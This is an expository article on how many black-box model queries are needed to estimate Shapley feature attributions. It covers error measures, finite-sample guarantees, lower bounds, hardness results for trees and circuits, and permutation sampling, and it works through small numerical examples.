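# How many model queries it takes to estimate Shapley values, and what accuracy can be guaranteed

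## What is a Shapley value, and what does a guarantee on an estimate say?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the result of joint work among the participants. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, for a branch of game theory in which players form alliances and each alliance can earn a certain sum. Machine learning researchers later used the rule to divide a model's output among its input features. If a model scores loan applications, for example, Shapley values show a lender how much of a score came from income and how much from past defaults. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several earlier explanation methods under this rule and named the result SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. Their software library is still the best-known tool for computing SHAP values.

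For an arbitrary model, the number of model runs needed to compute exact Shapley values doubles with each added feature, so twenty features take about a million runs and thirty take about a billion. Practitioners therefore run the model on a sample of cases and estimate the values from the results. How far such an estimate can be from the exact values after a given number of runs depends on what one assumes about the model and how one measures the error.

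### From a game to a model

There are n players, numbered 1 to n, and N is the set of all of them. A coalition is any subset S of N, including the empty set ∅ and N itself, so there are 2^n coalitions. A value function v assigns a number v(S) to each coalition S. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that does not contain i is the change in value when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

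Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In one of his examples, each player owns a left or a right glove, and only a pair can be sold, for a dollar. If two players own right gloves and one owns a left glove, the owner of the left glove gets two thirds of the dollar and each of the others gets a sixth. This is because, when the players join in random order, the owner of the left glove completes a pair unless they join first, which happens in a third of all orders.

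For a model the players are the input features, but a model is not yet a game. A trained model f expects a number in every slot, and someone has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. The simplest answer uses a second input, the baseline, which stands for "no information": an average customer, say, or a black image. Let x be the input to explain and y the baseline. Then

v(S) = f(xˢ), where xˢ takes feature i from x if i is in S, and from y if it is not.

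Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the resulting numbers Baseline Shapley values. A small case shows the construction. Let f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁ + x₂·x₃, with input (1, 1, 1) and baseline (0, 0, 0). Three features give eight coalitions, and each one takes a single run of the model:

| Coalition S | Input to the model | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
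| {1} | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| {2} | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| {3} | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| {1, 2} | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| {1, 3} | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| {2, 3} | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | (1, 1, 1) | 2 |

Feature 1 adds 1 whatever else is present. Features 2 and 3 add 1 together, but neither adds anything without the other, so we need a rule for dividing that 1 between them. The Shapley values are (1, 1/2, 1/2), which divide it equally.

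Shapley values depend a good deal on the baseline. If the baseline is (0, 1, 0) instead of (0, 0, 0), feature 2 equals 1 whether or not it is "present", and the Shapley values become (1, 0, 1) for the same model and input. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, consider the choice of a single baseline somewhat arbitrary and prefer to average the model's output over many replacement values. These values can come from all the data (marginal Shapley values) or only from data consistent with the features that are present (conditional Shapley values). Conditional values can credit a feature that the model ignores. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model is y², but a second feature x receives half the credit because it is correlated with y in the data. Chen, Covert and colleagues consider this behaviour useful because it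 can reveal that a model relies on a protected characteristic through a correlated feature.

Better estimation could not solve any of these problems. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem that singles out Shapley values takes v as fixed and leaves its choice open. The theory of estimation also starts from a fixed v. With a single baseline, each v(S) is one exact model output, but the averaged versions are estimated from data, so a query returns a slightly noisy number.

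### Two forms of one formula

The subset form of the Shapley value is a weighted sum of marginal contributions over all coalitions that lack player i:

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of players in S. The weight equals 1/n divided by the number of coalitions of size |S| that exclude i, so each size from 0 to n − 1 has total weight 1/n. In the example, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each one-player coalition and 1/3 for the two-player coalition. Player 2 adds 1 to {3} and to {1, 3}, and 0 to ∅ and {1}, so φ₂ = 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2.

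The random-order form is closer to Shapley's own description. Line the players up in a random order, all n! orders being equally likely, and let P be the set of players who come before i. Then

φᵢ = E[ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ],

where E denotes the average over orders. The two forms agree because exactly |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! orders place the members of S before i and everyone else after. For three players there are only six orders to check:

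| Order | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In this second form, a Shapley value is the mean of a very large population of marginal contributions, so standard statistical methods can estimate it from a sample.

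The case for this particular average, rather than some other, rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that lacks both receive the same value.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives 0.
- Additivity: the values for a sum of two value functions are the sums of their values.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. Shapley used three, the first of which covered both efficiency and null players (Sobolev, *Shapley value*). Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that for a given game v it is enough to impose the axioms on v's subgames and the sums and differences of these, rather than on every game. In the small example, the axioms give the answer without a formula. Additivity splits f into x₁ and x₂·x₃. In the first part, players 2 and 3 are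 null, so player 1 gets the full value of 1. In the second part, player 1 is null, and by symmetry players 2 and 3 get 1/2 each.

The axioms hold for v, but not necessarily for the model f. Under conditional values, a feature that the model ignores can therefore receive credit without violating the null-player axiom, because the feature still changes v.

### Counting queries

An estimator that works for any model treats v as a black box. In each query, it picks a coalition S and receives the number v(S). It can use earlier answers to choose the next coalition, but it has no access to the model's weights or internal structure. Much faster methods exist for linear models and decision trees, but they fall outside the black-box setting because they exploit the model's structure. We measure the work needed for an estimate by the number of queries. Computing a Shapley value directly from the subset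 formula takes 2^n queries, one for each coalition.

It is reasonable to count only queries and ignore the rest of the arithmetic because each query runs the whole model. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, compare the two for their estimator, which fits a regression to m queries. With n features, collecting the samples and solving the regression takes on the order of mn² + n³ steps. Running the same m queries through a single layer of a neural network takes about mn² steps even if the layers are only n units wide, and real networks are far larger. With twenty features, n² is 400, while a network with a billion parameters performs roughly a billion multiplications per run. When v averages over a hundred baselines, each query requires a hundred such runs.

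The example used to compare methods has n = 20 features and a v that lies between 0 and 1, as when the model outputs a probability. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 coalitions, so at ten milliseconds a query, computing exact Shapley values for one prediction would take almost three hours. The target is an error below 0.05, with a failure chance of at most 0.05.

### The parts of a guarantee

Those two numbers are ε and δ. An (ε, δ) guarantee for an estimate φ̂ of the Shapley values φ has the form

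P( error of φ̂ < ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the estimator's random choice of coalitions, not over models or inputs, so the guarantee holds for any model and input it covers. With δ = 0.05, if a user explains a thousand predictions, up to fifty of the estimates on average will miss the stated accuracy, and the user can't tell from the guarantee which ones.

A guarantee also needs a specified class of value functions. Without such a restriction, no error bound can be proved from a sample, because a single coalition outside it could have an arbitrarily large value. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2013) assumes that the user knows either the variance or the range of a player's marginal contributions. A more common choice is to bound v itself. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) defines query complexity as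 the smallest number of queries that achieves the (ε, δ) guarantee for every v with values between −C and C, for some constant C. An upper bound on the query complexity is a number of queries that suffices for the whole class, and a lower bound is a number that any method needs.

The guarantee has to hold for every function in the class, so the worst function determines how many queries are needed. Li and colleagues observe that the worst function is very often one that jumps between C and −C from one coalition to the next. Few trained models behave this way, so a worst-case bound will usually be pessimistic for a particular model.

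### What counts as error

What remains is the measure of error, and here published results are easy to misread. Suppose that an estimator returns (1, 0.6, 0.4) in the three-feature example, where the truth is (1, 0.5, 0.5). Depending on the measure, the error of this one estimate is any of the following:

| Measure | Definition | For (1, 0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum error | largest \|φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ\| over all players | 0.1 |
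| ℓ2 error, ‖φ̂ − φ‖₂ | square root of the summed squared errors | 0.141 |
| Relative error of one player | \|φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ\| / \|φᵢ\|, largest over players | 20% |
| Relative squared ℓ2 error | ‖φ̂ − φ‖₂² / ‖φ‖₂² | 0.013 |
| Excess regression loss | how far the loss of φ̂ exceeds the smallest possible loss | 4% |

Maximum error and ℓ2 error convert into each other by a simple chain:

maximum error ≤ ℓ2 error ≤ √n · maximum error.

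The right-hand side is reached when the estimates for all n players are off by the same amount. A maximum error of ε therefore allows an ℓ2 error of up to ε√n, which is 0.224 for twenty features and ε = 0.05. Conversely, guaranteeing an ℓ2 error of 0.05 by bounding each player's error separately requires a bound of 0.05/√20, or about 0.011, for every player. The sample sizes that follow from standard inequalities grow with 1/ε², so this tighter bound multiplies them by n. At equal ε, a bound on ℓ2 error is therefore stronger than a bound on maximum error, and comparing a query count proved for one with a count proved for the other can mislead by a factor of twenty even with only twenty features.

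An absolute error also has to be judged against the size of the values. In the numerical case, efficiency means that the twenty values add up to v(N) − v(∅), which is at most 1. If the features share the credit equally, each value is at most 0.05, and an estimator that returned 0 for every feature without running the model would be off by no more than 0.05. An accuracy of ε = 0.05 is therefore enough to pick out a feature that dominates the prediction, but it is of little use for ranking features with small values.

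A bound on each player's relative error would remove the difficulty, but no estimator can guarantee one for every v without about 2^n queries. Experimental papers usually report relative error for the whole vector instead. Musco and Witter divide the squared ℓ2 error by the squared length of φ. *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) does the same, although its theorems bound the plain ℓ2 error. Squaring makes a small error look even smaller. An estimate with a relative squared error of 0.01 is off by a tenth of the length of φ, and it can still be badly wrong for a feature with a small value.

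The last row of the table comes from a different description of the Shapley values. They are the vector whose coalition sums best fit v by weighted least squares, among all vectors whose entries add up to v(N) − v(∅). The loss is the weighted sum of squared misfits. In the example, the true Shapley values have a loss of 1/6 rather than 0 because no additive function can reproduce x₂·x₃. The estimate (1, 0.6, 0.4) has a loss about 4 percent higher. Some theorems guarantee only that the loss of φ̂ is at most 1 + ε times the smallest loss.

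Musco and Witter relate excess loss to the ordinary measures by showing that, for an estimate with the correct total, it equals the squared ℓ2 error divided by n. The ℓ2 error allowed by a given percentage of excess loss therefore depends on the model's smallest loss. In the example, 5 percent allows an ℓ2 error of 0.158. For a purely additive model the smallest loss is zero, so the same guarantee requires the estimate to be exact. When a model has many interactions, the smallest loss is large, and so is the ℓ2 error that the guarantee allows.

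### Statements about the limit and statements about a sample

If we estimate a Shapley value by averaging sampled marginal contributions, the textbook 95 percent confidence interval is the sample mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the distribution of the sample mean approaches a normal curve as the number of samples goes to infinity. The guarantee is therefore asymptotic, and Maleki and colleagues objected to an earlier analysis by Castro and colleagues for this reason. With any finite number of samples, the normal curve is an approximation whose error depends on the distribution of the marginal contributions, which the user does not know. The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds this error, but applying it requires knowing more about the distribution than querying a black box can provide.

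The gap can be large. In the twenty-feature case, suppose a model outputs 1 when all twenty features keep their real values and 0 otherwise. A feature changes the output only if it comes last in the order, so each Shapley value is 1/20. With twenty random orders, the probability that a given feature comes last in none of them is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. All its sampled contributions are then 0, so the estimated standard error is also 0, and the "95 percent" interval is the single point 0, which misses the true value. Knowing the exact variance helps, but the interval still misses about 7.5 percent of the time instead of 5. More samples would shrink the discrepancy, though the central limit theorem alone does not give the number needed.

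A finite-sample guarantee holds for a stated number of samples. Most such guarantees come from two classical inequalities. Let φ̂ᵢ be the average of m independent marginal contributions of player i.

Chebyshev's inequality needs an upper bound σ² on the variance of one marginal contribution:

P( |φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ| ≥ ε ) ≤ σ² / (mε²).

The probability that the estimate is off by ε or more is at most the variance of the average divided by ε². Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives m = σ²/(δε²), rounded up. Li and colleagues note that the same reasoning works for the whole vector, so the probability that the ℓ2 error reaches ε is at most the mean squared ℓ2 error divided by ε². Any proved bound on the mean squared error therefore also gives an (ε, δ) guarantee, though a weak one.

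Hoeffding's inequality needs the range r, the distance between the smallest and largest values that a marginal contribution can take:

P( |φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp( −2mε² / r² ).

Under Hoeffding's inequality, the bound on the chance of an error larger than ε falls exponentially with the number of samples, and the required number is m = r² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), again rounded up. Hoeffding's inequality requires the samples to be independent, whereas Chebyshev's only requires them to be uncorrelated.

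With v between 0 and 1, a marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1. So r = 2, and the variance cannot exceed 1. For one player and ε = 0.05 the two inequalities call for these numbers of sampled contributions:

| Inequality and assumption | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, σ² = 1 | 8,000 | 400,000 |
| Chebyshev, σ² = 0.01 | 80 | 4,000 |
| Hoeffding, r = 2 | 2,952 | 6,081 |

Chebyshev's bound on the number of samples grows with 1/δ and becomes impractically large when failures must be rare, while Hoeffding's grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Much of the later work on these bounds tries to replace the first kind of dependence with the second. However, a small variance lowers Chebyshev's bound but not this form of Hoeffding's. If a feature's contributions barely vary from one coalition to the next, 80 samples are enough, provided the user knows that the variance is that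 small. A black-box model doesn't come with that information, whereas the range of the contributions follows directly from the bounds on v.

These counts are for one player, and each marginal contribution takes two queries. Using the Hoeffding count separately for each of the twenty features would take 2 × 2,952 × 20 = 118,080 queries, about a ninth of the full enumeration. The resulting guarantee allows each feature's estimate a 5 percent chance of failure, which is weaker than a 5 percent limit on the chance that any of the twenty fails.

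## What can no estimator promise without about 2^n queries?

Full enumeration of the twenty-feature example takes 1,048,576 queries, and a black-box method that must always return the exact values cannot save even one of them. To see why, collect the terms of the subset formula by coalition. Each φᵢ is then a weighted sum of all 2^n values v(S), and the weight of v(S) is

- (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! if i belongs to S,
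- −|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! if i does not.

None of these weights is zero, so changing v on a single coalition T changes every player's Shapley value. An algorithm that never queries T receives the same answers before and after the change and returns the same result, which must be wrong for at least one of the two value functions. In the three-feature example, an algorithm that skips {2, 3} returns the same result whether v({2, 3}) is 1 or 0, but the Shapley values are (1, 1/2, 1/2) in the first case and (4/3, 1/3, 1/3) in the second.

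The weights differ enormously. For player i, the coalitions ∅, {i}, N∖{i} and N each have a weight of 1/n, ignoring the sign. With twenty players, a coalition of ten has a weight of 1/1,847,560, so changing its value from 0 to 1 moves a Shapley value by about half a millionth. Few users would care about an error that small. Whether an estimator can ignore such a coalition depends on whether its guarantee is relative or additive.

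### Relative accuracy and the hidden coalition

A relative guarantee keeps each estimate within a fixed percentage, or a constant factor, of the true value. Musco and Witter show why no estimator can promise this without about 2^n queries. Suppose the function v is either 0 on every coalition, or 1 on a single coalition T and 0 elsewhere. In the first case, all Shapley values are 0, and only an estimate of exactly 0 meets the guarantee. In the second, every Shapley value is non-zero, and an estimate of 0 is off by 100 percent. The estimator therefore has to find T to distinguish the two cases, but until it does, every query returns 0 and rules out only the coalition queried.

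Choosing the coalitions at random hardly helps. Suppose an estimator makes at most m queries, and run it on the function that is 0 everywhere. Averaged over all coalitions, the chance that it queries a given one is at most m/2^n, so some coalition T has a chance no higher than that. With probability at least 1 − δ − m/2^n, the estimator misses T and returns 0. Now change v(T) to 1. The same runs occur with the same probability, and they all return a wrong answer. This probability must not exceed δ, so

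m ≥ (1 − 2δ) · 2^n.

For twenty features and δ = 0.05, that is 943,719 queries, so accepting a 5 percent chance of failure reduces the number of queries by only a tenth.

The same problem arises for individual features in models whose output isn't always 0. If we start with any model that ignores feature 20 and change its output on one coalition of ten features, the Shapley value of feature 20 moves from 0 to about half a millionth, positive or negative. A relative guarantee for that feature again requires finding the coalition.

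The objection is sound for the whole vector. Two queries give the total d = v(N) − v(∅), and the Shapley values sum to d (efficiency), so the length of φ is at least |d|/√n. If d is not zero, an estimate with ℓ2 error below ε|d|/√n has relative ℓ2 error below ε. An estimator can therefore guarantee relative accuracy for the whole vector when the total is not too small, but not for each feature separately. Musco and Witter give the hidden coalition as a reason to bound the regression loss instead, and the hidden-coalition argument does not rule out such a bound.

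### When the algorithm can read the model

The counting argument assumes that an algorithm learns about v only through queries. If it instead receives v as a circuit, a network of logic gates whose n input bits mark which players are present, it can inspect the gates and perhaps locate T without trying every coalition. But deciding whether any input makes a circuit output 1 is the circuit satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in time polynomial in the size of the input, and one that did could be used to solve all the others in polynomial time. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore guarantee relative accuracy unless P = NP. Unlike the proved bound on black-box queries, this limit depends on the conjecture that P ≠ NP.

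The same difficulty arises for tree ensembles that classify by majority vote, which are in everyday use. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove this in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. They start from a logical formula made of m clauses, all of which must hold, and build one small decision tree per clause. Each tree votes 1 if its clause is true and one extra feature is present. They then add m − 1 trees that always vote 0. A majority of the 2m − 1 votes is m, so the ensemble outputs 1 only when every clause is true and the extra feature is present.

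The extra feature can raise the output but never lower it, so its Baseline Shapley value is positive if some assignment satisfies the formula and zero otherwise. Deciding which case holds is NP-hard, and any algorithm with a relative guarantee would decide it. Marzouk and colleagues show that exact Baseline Shapley values are also intractable for neural networks with sigmoid units, under a standard conjecture. Their proof encodes a weighted vote in the network, because deciding whether a given voter can ever change the outcome is already hard.

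### Structure that removes the barrier

A linear model is the simplest exception. If f(x) = c + Σ wᵢxᵢ, feature i adds wᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ) to every coalition it joins, so that is its Shapley value. Someone who knows that v is additive can find all the Shapley values without knowing the weights, by querying ∅ and the n single-player coalitions.

Decision trees are almost as easy. Consider one leaf with output c. The path to it may require some features to have their real values (call this set A) and others to have their baseline values (set B). The leaf contributes c to v(S) exactly when S contains all of A and none of B. In a random order, a player in A switches this contribution on if it comes last among A and before everyone in B. A player in B switches it off if it comes first among B and after everyone in A. With a players in A and b in B, the leaf therefore adds

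- c · (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)! to the value of each player in A,
- −c · a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)! to the value of each player in B.

Summing over the leaves gives exact Shapley values, and the work grows with the number of leaves rather than with 2^n. The product x₂·x₃ corresponds to one leaf with c = 1, A = {2, 3} and an empty B, so features 2 and 3 each get 1/2, as before.

A regression ensemble adds up the outputs of its trees, so by additivity we can compute its Shapley values tree by tree. The classification ensembles above are much harder because a majority vote is not a sum. Marzouk and colleagues prove that we can compute exact baseline and marginal Shapley values in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and regression ensembles. Their result covers replacement values drawn from hidden Markov models, a class of distributions that includes both finite datasets and independent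 features. TreeSHAP, the tree algorithm in the SHAP library, handles only finite datasets. Computing exact conditional Shapley values is NP-hard even for a single decision tree and a finite dataset.

A small change to a problem can determine whether its exact Shapley values are practical to compute. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (Lyu and Peng, 2026) treats the training points as players and lets v(S) measure how well a model built from the points in S predicts one validation point. The prediction is a weighted average over the K nearest points in S, so v(S) depends only on the total weight of those points and their total weighted target. If the weights take a limited number of levels, many coalitions share the same total weight, and the algorithm can add up their squared errors as a group. With K = 5 and 100,000 training points, this takes 8.5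 seconds per validation point, although there are 2^100,000 coalitions. If absolute error replaces squared error and K grows with the training set, the exact problem becomes #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP-complete problem.

Convex games show that exact and relative accuracy can come apart. A game is convex if a player's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows. Yamazaki and Matsui (2025), in *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games*, study an example in which a bankrupt firm leaves an estate E and creditor i claims wᵢ. A coalition's value is what remains after it has paid all outside claims in full, or 0 if nothing remains:

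v(S) = max( 0, E − Σ_{j ∉ S} wⱼ ).

Computing exact Shapley values is hard here. Suppose the estate is half the sum of all claims, rounded down, and one creditor claims 1 while every other claim is even. Yamazaki and Matsui show that the small creditor's Shapley value is below 1/2 if the other claims can be split into two groups with equal sums, and exactly 1/2 if they can't. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete.

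Sampling nevertheless gives relative accuracy. No claim can usefully exceed the estate, so we may assume wᵢ ≤ E. Creditor i's marginal contribution then lies between 0 and wᵢ, and it equals wᵢ whenever i comes last in the order. This happens in a fraction 1/n of all orders, so φᵢ is at least wᵢ/n. An additive error of εwᵢ/n is therefore a relative error of at most ε. Applying Hoeffding's inequality with range wᵢ, and dividing the failure chance equally among the n players, gives

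M = n² ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²)

random orders, enough for every player's relative error to stay below ε. The proof carries over to any convex game without negative contributions, because the largest contribution always comes in last place. Yamazaki and Matsui credit Liben-Nowell and colleagues with an earlier result for convex games in general.

A polynomial bound can still require more queries than full enumeration when the number of players is moderate. With twenty players and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 535,000 orders of about twenty queries each. The total exceeds ten million queries, about ten times as many as full enumeration. With forty players, the total is just under a hundred million queries, while full enumeration requires more than a trillion. If the estate covers at least half of all claims, each φᵢ is at least wᵢ/2, and Yamazaki and Matsui reduce the requirement to 2 ln(2n/δ)/ε²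 orders. For twenty players, that is 5,348 orders, or about 100,000 queries.

A relative guarantee can take exponentially many queries even if the game is monotone, meaning that adding a player never lowers the value. Let v(S) be 1 if S contains at least ten of players 1 to 19, and 0 otherwise. Player 20 adds nothing, so φ₂₀ = 0. If we pick nine of the other players and change the value of the coalition of those nine and player 20 from 0 to 1, the game is still monotone, but φ₂₀ becomes positive. There are 92,378 ways to pick the nine, so by the earlier argument, a relative guarantee with δ = 0.05 takes at least 83,141 queries. This number almost doubles with each added player.

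Allocation problems also have structure that an estimator can use. *Fair Division by Contribution* (Bei, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines v(S) as the largest total value that the agents in S can create by sharing a set of divisible goods. If each agent's output is linear in the goods it receives, the exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time. If returns diminish, a polynomial number of samples is enough to estimate how close the best allocation comes to giving every agent its Shapley value.

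All these methods require access to the structure or an assumption about it. The tree formula needs the splits, and the nearest-neighbour algorithm needs the distances. Someone who wrongly assumes that x₁ + x₂·x₃ is additive would query ∅ and the single features and obtain (1, 0, 0) instead of (1, 1/2, 1/2). One more query, on all three features, would expose the mistake, because it returns 2 while the estimated values add up to 1. But no small set of queries can confirm that a black box is additive or convex, since a single unqueried coalition may break the pattern.

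### Additive error and lower bounds

The hidden coalition doesn't matter under an additive guarantee with ε = 0.05. If v lies between 0 and 1, changing it on one coalition of ten players moves no Shapley value by more than a millionth. Moving a value by 0.05 through coalitions of this size would require changing many of them, and a random sample would soon include some. An estimator can therefore meet this guarantee with far fewer than 2^n queries, though not with arbitrarily few.

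Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, prove a lower bound for a close relative of the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value of player i is the plain average of its marginal contributions over all 2^(n−1) coalitions that exclude it:

βᵢ = (1 / 2^(n−1)) · Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, unlike the Shapley value, so it depends mostly on coalitions of medium size. In the glove game, the Banzhaf values are 3/4 for the owner of the left glove and 1/4 for each of the others. They add up to 5/4 although the gloves are worth only one dollar, so the Banzhaf value violates efficiency.

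Wang and Jia show that any estimator with an (ε, δ) guarantee on the maximum error, for a fixed δ below 1/2, needs Ω(1/ε) queries, that is, at least a constant times 1/ε. Their proof uses Yao's minimax principle: to show that every randomised algorithm fails on some input, it is enough to find a random input on which every deterministic algorithm fails too often. They choose between two families of value functions by tossing a fair coin:

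- In one family, player i never changes the value, so βᵢ = 0.
- In the other, a randomly placed fraction 2ε of the coalitions S without i have v(S) = 0 and v(S ∪ {i}) = 1. For all other S, player i changes nothing, so βᵢ = 2ε.

An estimator with an error below ε must tell the families apart, and for that it has to hit at least one of the special coalitions. Each query does so with probability at most 2ε. After m queries, the chance of a wrong answer is therefore at least (1 − 2mε)/2, and keeping it below δ requires

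m ≥ (1 − 2δ) / (2ε).

With ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is only nine queries. It is weak because a single lucky query can reveal the answer. Wang and Jia's estimator needs on the order of 1/ε² queries, which is more than the lower bound by a factor of 1/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors.

A harder pair of families closes this gap and also covers Shapley values. The argument below is a derivation from a standard fact about biased coins, not a quoted theorem. For a given player i, the four coalitions with weight 1/n have fixed values, v(∅) = v({i}) = 0 and v(N∖{i}) = v(N) = 1. Every other coalition's value is drawn independently from {0, 1}. The probability of a 1 is 1/2 + b if the coalition contains i and 1/2 − b if it does not.

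On average, φᵢ is then 2b(1 − 2/n). It varies little around this average when n is large, because it combines very many independent draws. With a hundred players, its standard deviation is about 0.001. If we had not fixed the four heavy coalitions, they alone would have added random variation of order 1/n.

The other family swaps the two probabilities, which makes φᵢ negative. If 2b is slightly larger than ε, an estimator with an error below ε must return a positive number for nearly every function in one family and a negative number for nearly every function in the other.

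Each new query reveals one draw. If we swap 0 and 1 in the answers for coalitions without i, every answer becomes a flip of the same coin, which shows 1 with probability either 1/2 + b or 1/2 − b. The flips are independent, so the choice of coalitions doesn't help, and the estimator is in effect testing which way the coin is biased. After m flips, the expected number of ones differs by 2bm between the two coins, while the standard deviation of the count is about √m/2. The difference is large enough to detect only once m is on the order of 1/b², or equivalently 1/ε².

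The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality makes this precise. For any test based on m flips, the error probabilities under the two coins add up to at least ½ exp(−mD), where D = 2b ln((1 + 2b)/(1 − 2b)) is close to 8b², or 2ε². Both probabilities have to be at most about δ, so for large n, small ε and δ below 1/4, the estimator needs approximately

m ≥ ln(1/(4δ)) / (2ε²)

queries. With ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 320. Hoeffding's inequality asked for 2,952 sampled contributions, or 5,904 queries, to estimate one player's value to the same accuracy. For a single player and the class of all v between 0 and 1, better methods can therefore improve the constant but not the dependence on 1/ε². The same draws give the same bound for Banzhaf values, because no single answer is conclusive any more.

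Functions built from coin flips do not resemble trained models, and the bound need not hold for narrower classes of functions. For example, if v is known to be additive, n + 1 queries give exact Shapley values.

The derivation also concerns only one player, so it does not show how the number of queries must grow with n when all n estimates have to be accurate. Musco and Witter cite a related result that least-squares regression with n coefficients takes on the order of n/ε samples in the worst case to bring the loss within a factor 1 + ε of its minimum. That worst case is over all regression problems, whereas Shapley values come from one particular, highly symmetric regression, so the bound does not necessarily apply to them.

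## How many queries does permutation sampling need?

The random-order form of the Shapley value is almost an algorithm already: instead of averaging over all n! orders, average over a few thousand randomly drawn ones. Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, traces this estimator to Mann and Shapley, who applied it to the American electoral college in 1960. It works as follows:

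1. Query v(∅) and v(N) once.
2. Draw an order of the n players at random, all orders being equally likely.
3. Start with the empty coalition and add the players one at a time in that order, querying v after each addition.
4. Record each change in v as a marginal contribution of the player who has just joined.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for m independent orders, and average each player's m contributions.

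In the three-feature example, f = x₁ + x₂·x₃, the order 3, 1, 2 passes through the coalitions ∅, {3}, {1, 3} and N, whose values are 0, 0, 1 and 2. Player 3 therefore adds 0, and players 1 and 2 add 1 each. Only {3} and {1, 3} required new queries. In general an order passes through n + 1 coalitions, but the first and last are the same for every order, so m orders take at most

2 + m(n − 1)

queries. A program that stores its answers needs fewer, because some coalitions turn up more than once.

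According to *LandscapeSHAP* (2026), Štrumbelj and Kononenko popularised permutation sampling for explaining models, where the players are features. Their algorithm draws a separate set of orders for each player and computes only that player's contribution, using two queries per order. Collecting m contributions for each of n players then takes 2mn queries. Walking through whole orders takes about half as many, because each query is used in the contributions of both the player who has just joined and the one who joins next. That is still only two players per query, whereas some other estimators use every query for all players.

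Estimates from whole orders also satisfy some of the axioms exactly. Jansma shows that the contributions along any order add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the estimates have the correct total after a single order, and a player who never changes v receives exactly 0. Symmetry holds only on average. For example, the order 3, 1, 2 alone gives (1, 1, 0), although features 2 and 3 are interchangeable.

When v averages the model's output over many replacement values, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's algorithm draws a single replacement row for each order instead of computing the average. The result is still correct on average.

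### From a limit to a finite sample

Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, analysed the method for games in general. "Polynomial" refers to the running time, which grows polynomially with n for a fixed number of orders if a single query takes polynomial time. Their confidence interval is asymptotic because it relies on the central limit theorem. Under this approximation, m = 1.96²σ²/ε² orders give an error below ε with 95 percent confidence, where σ² is the variance of the player's marginal contributions. In the twenty-feature example σ² is at most 1, so the formula gives at most 1,537 orders for one feature at ε = 0.05.

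Maleki and colleagues replaced the normal approximation with the inequalities of Chebyshev and Hoeffding. Hoeffding's gives the better bound. For the same feature, it requires 2,952 orders, nearly twice as many as the normal approximation.

Their algorithm uses each order for all players and draws enough orders for the player that needs the most. Each player's bound still holds because that player's contributions from different orders are independent. Maleki and colleagues also give a third bound for players whose contributions vary far more widely than one would expect from the size of their Shapley value. In that bound, the error grows with the square root of the range r instead of with r. However, the bound contains unspecified constants, so it can't be used to calculate the number of queries needed.

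### A guarantee for all players at once

With twenty features, a 5 percent chance of failure for each could add up to a much larger chance that at least one estimate is wrong. The union bound limits that chance: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. It requires no independence between the events, which matters here because all n estimates come from the same orders. Adding Hoeffding's bound over n players gives

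P( maximum error ≥ ε ) ≤ 2n exp( −2mε² / r² ).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for m gives

m = r² ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²),

rounded up, where r is the largest range of any player's marginal contributions. Jansma states the bound in this form. The number of players enters only through a logarithm, so going from 20 features to 200 raises the number of orders from 5,348 to 7,190 in the running example. The number of queries grows faster, roughly like n ln n, because each order is longer.

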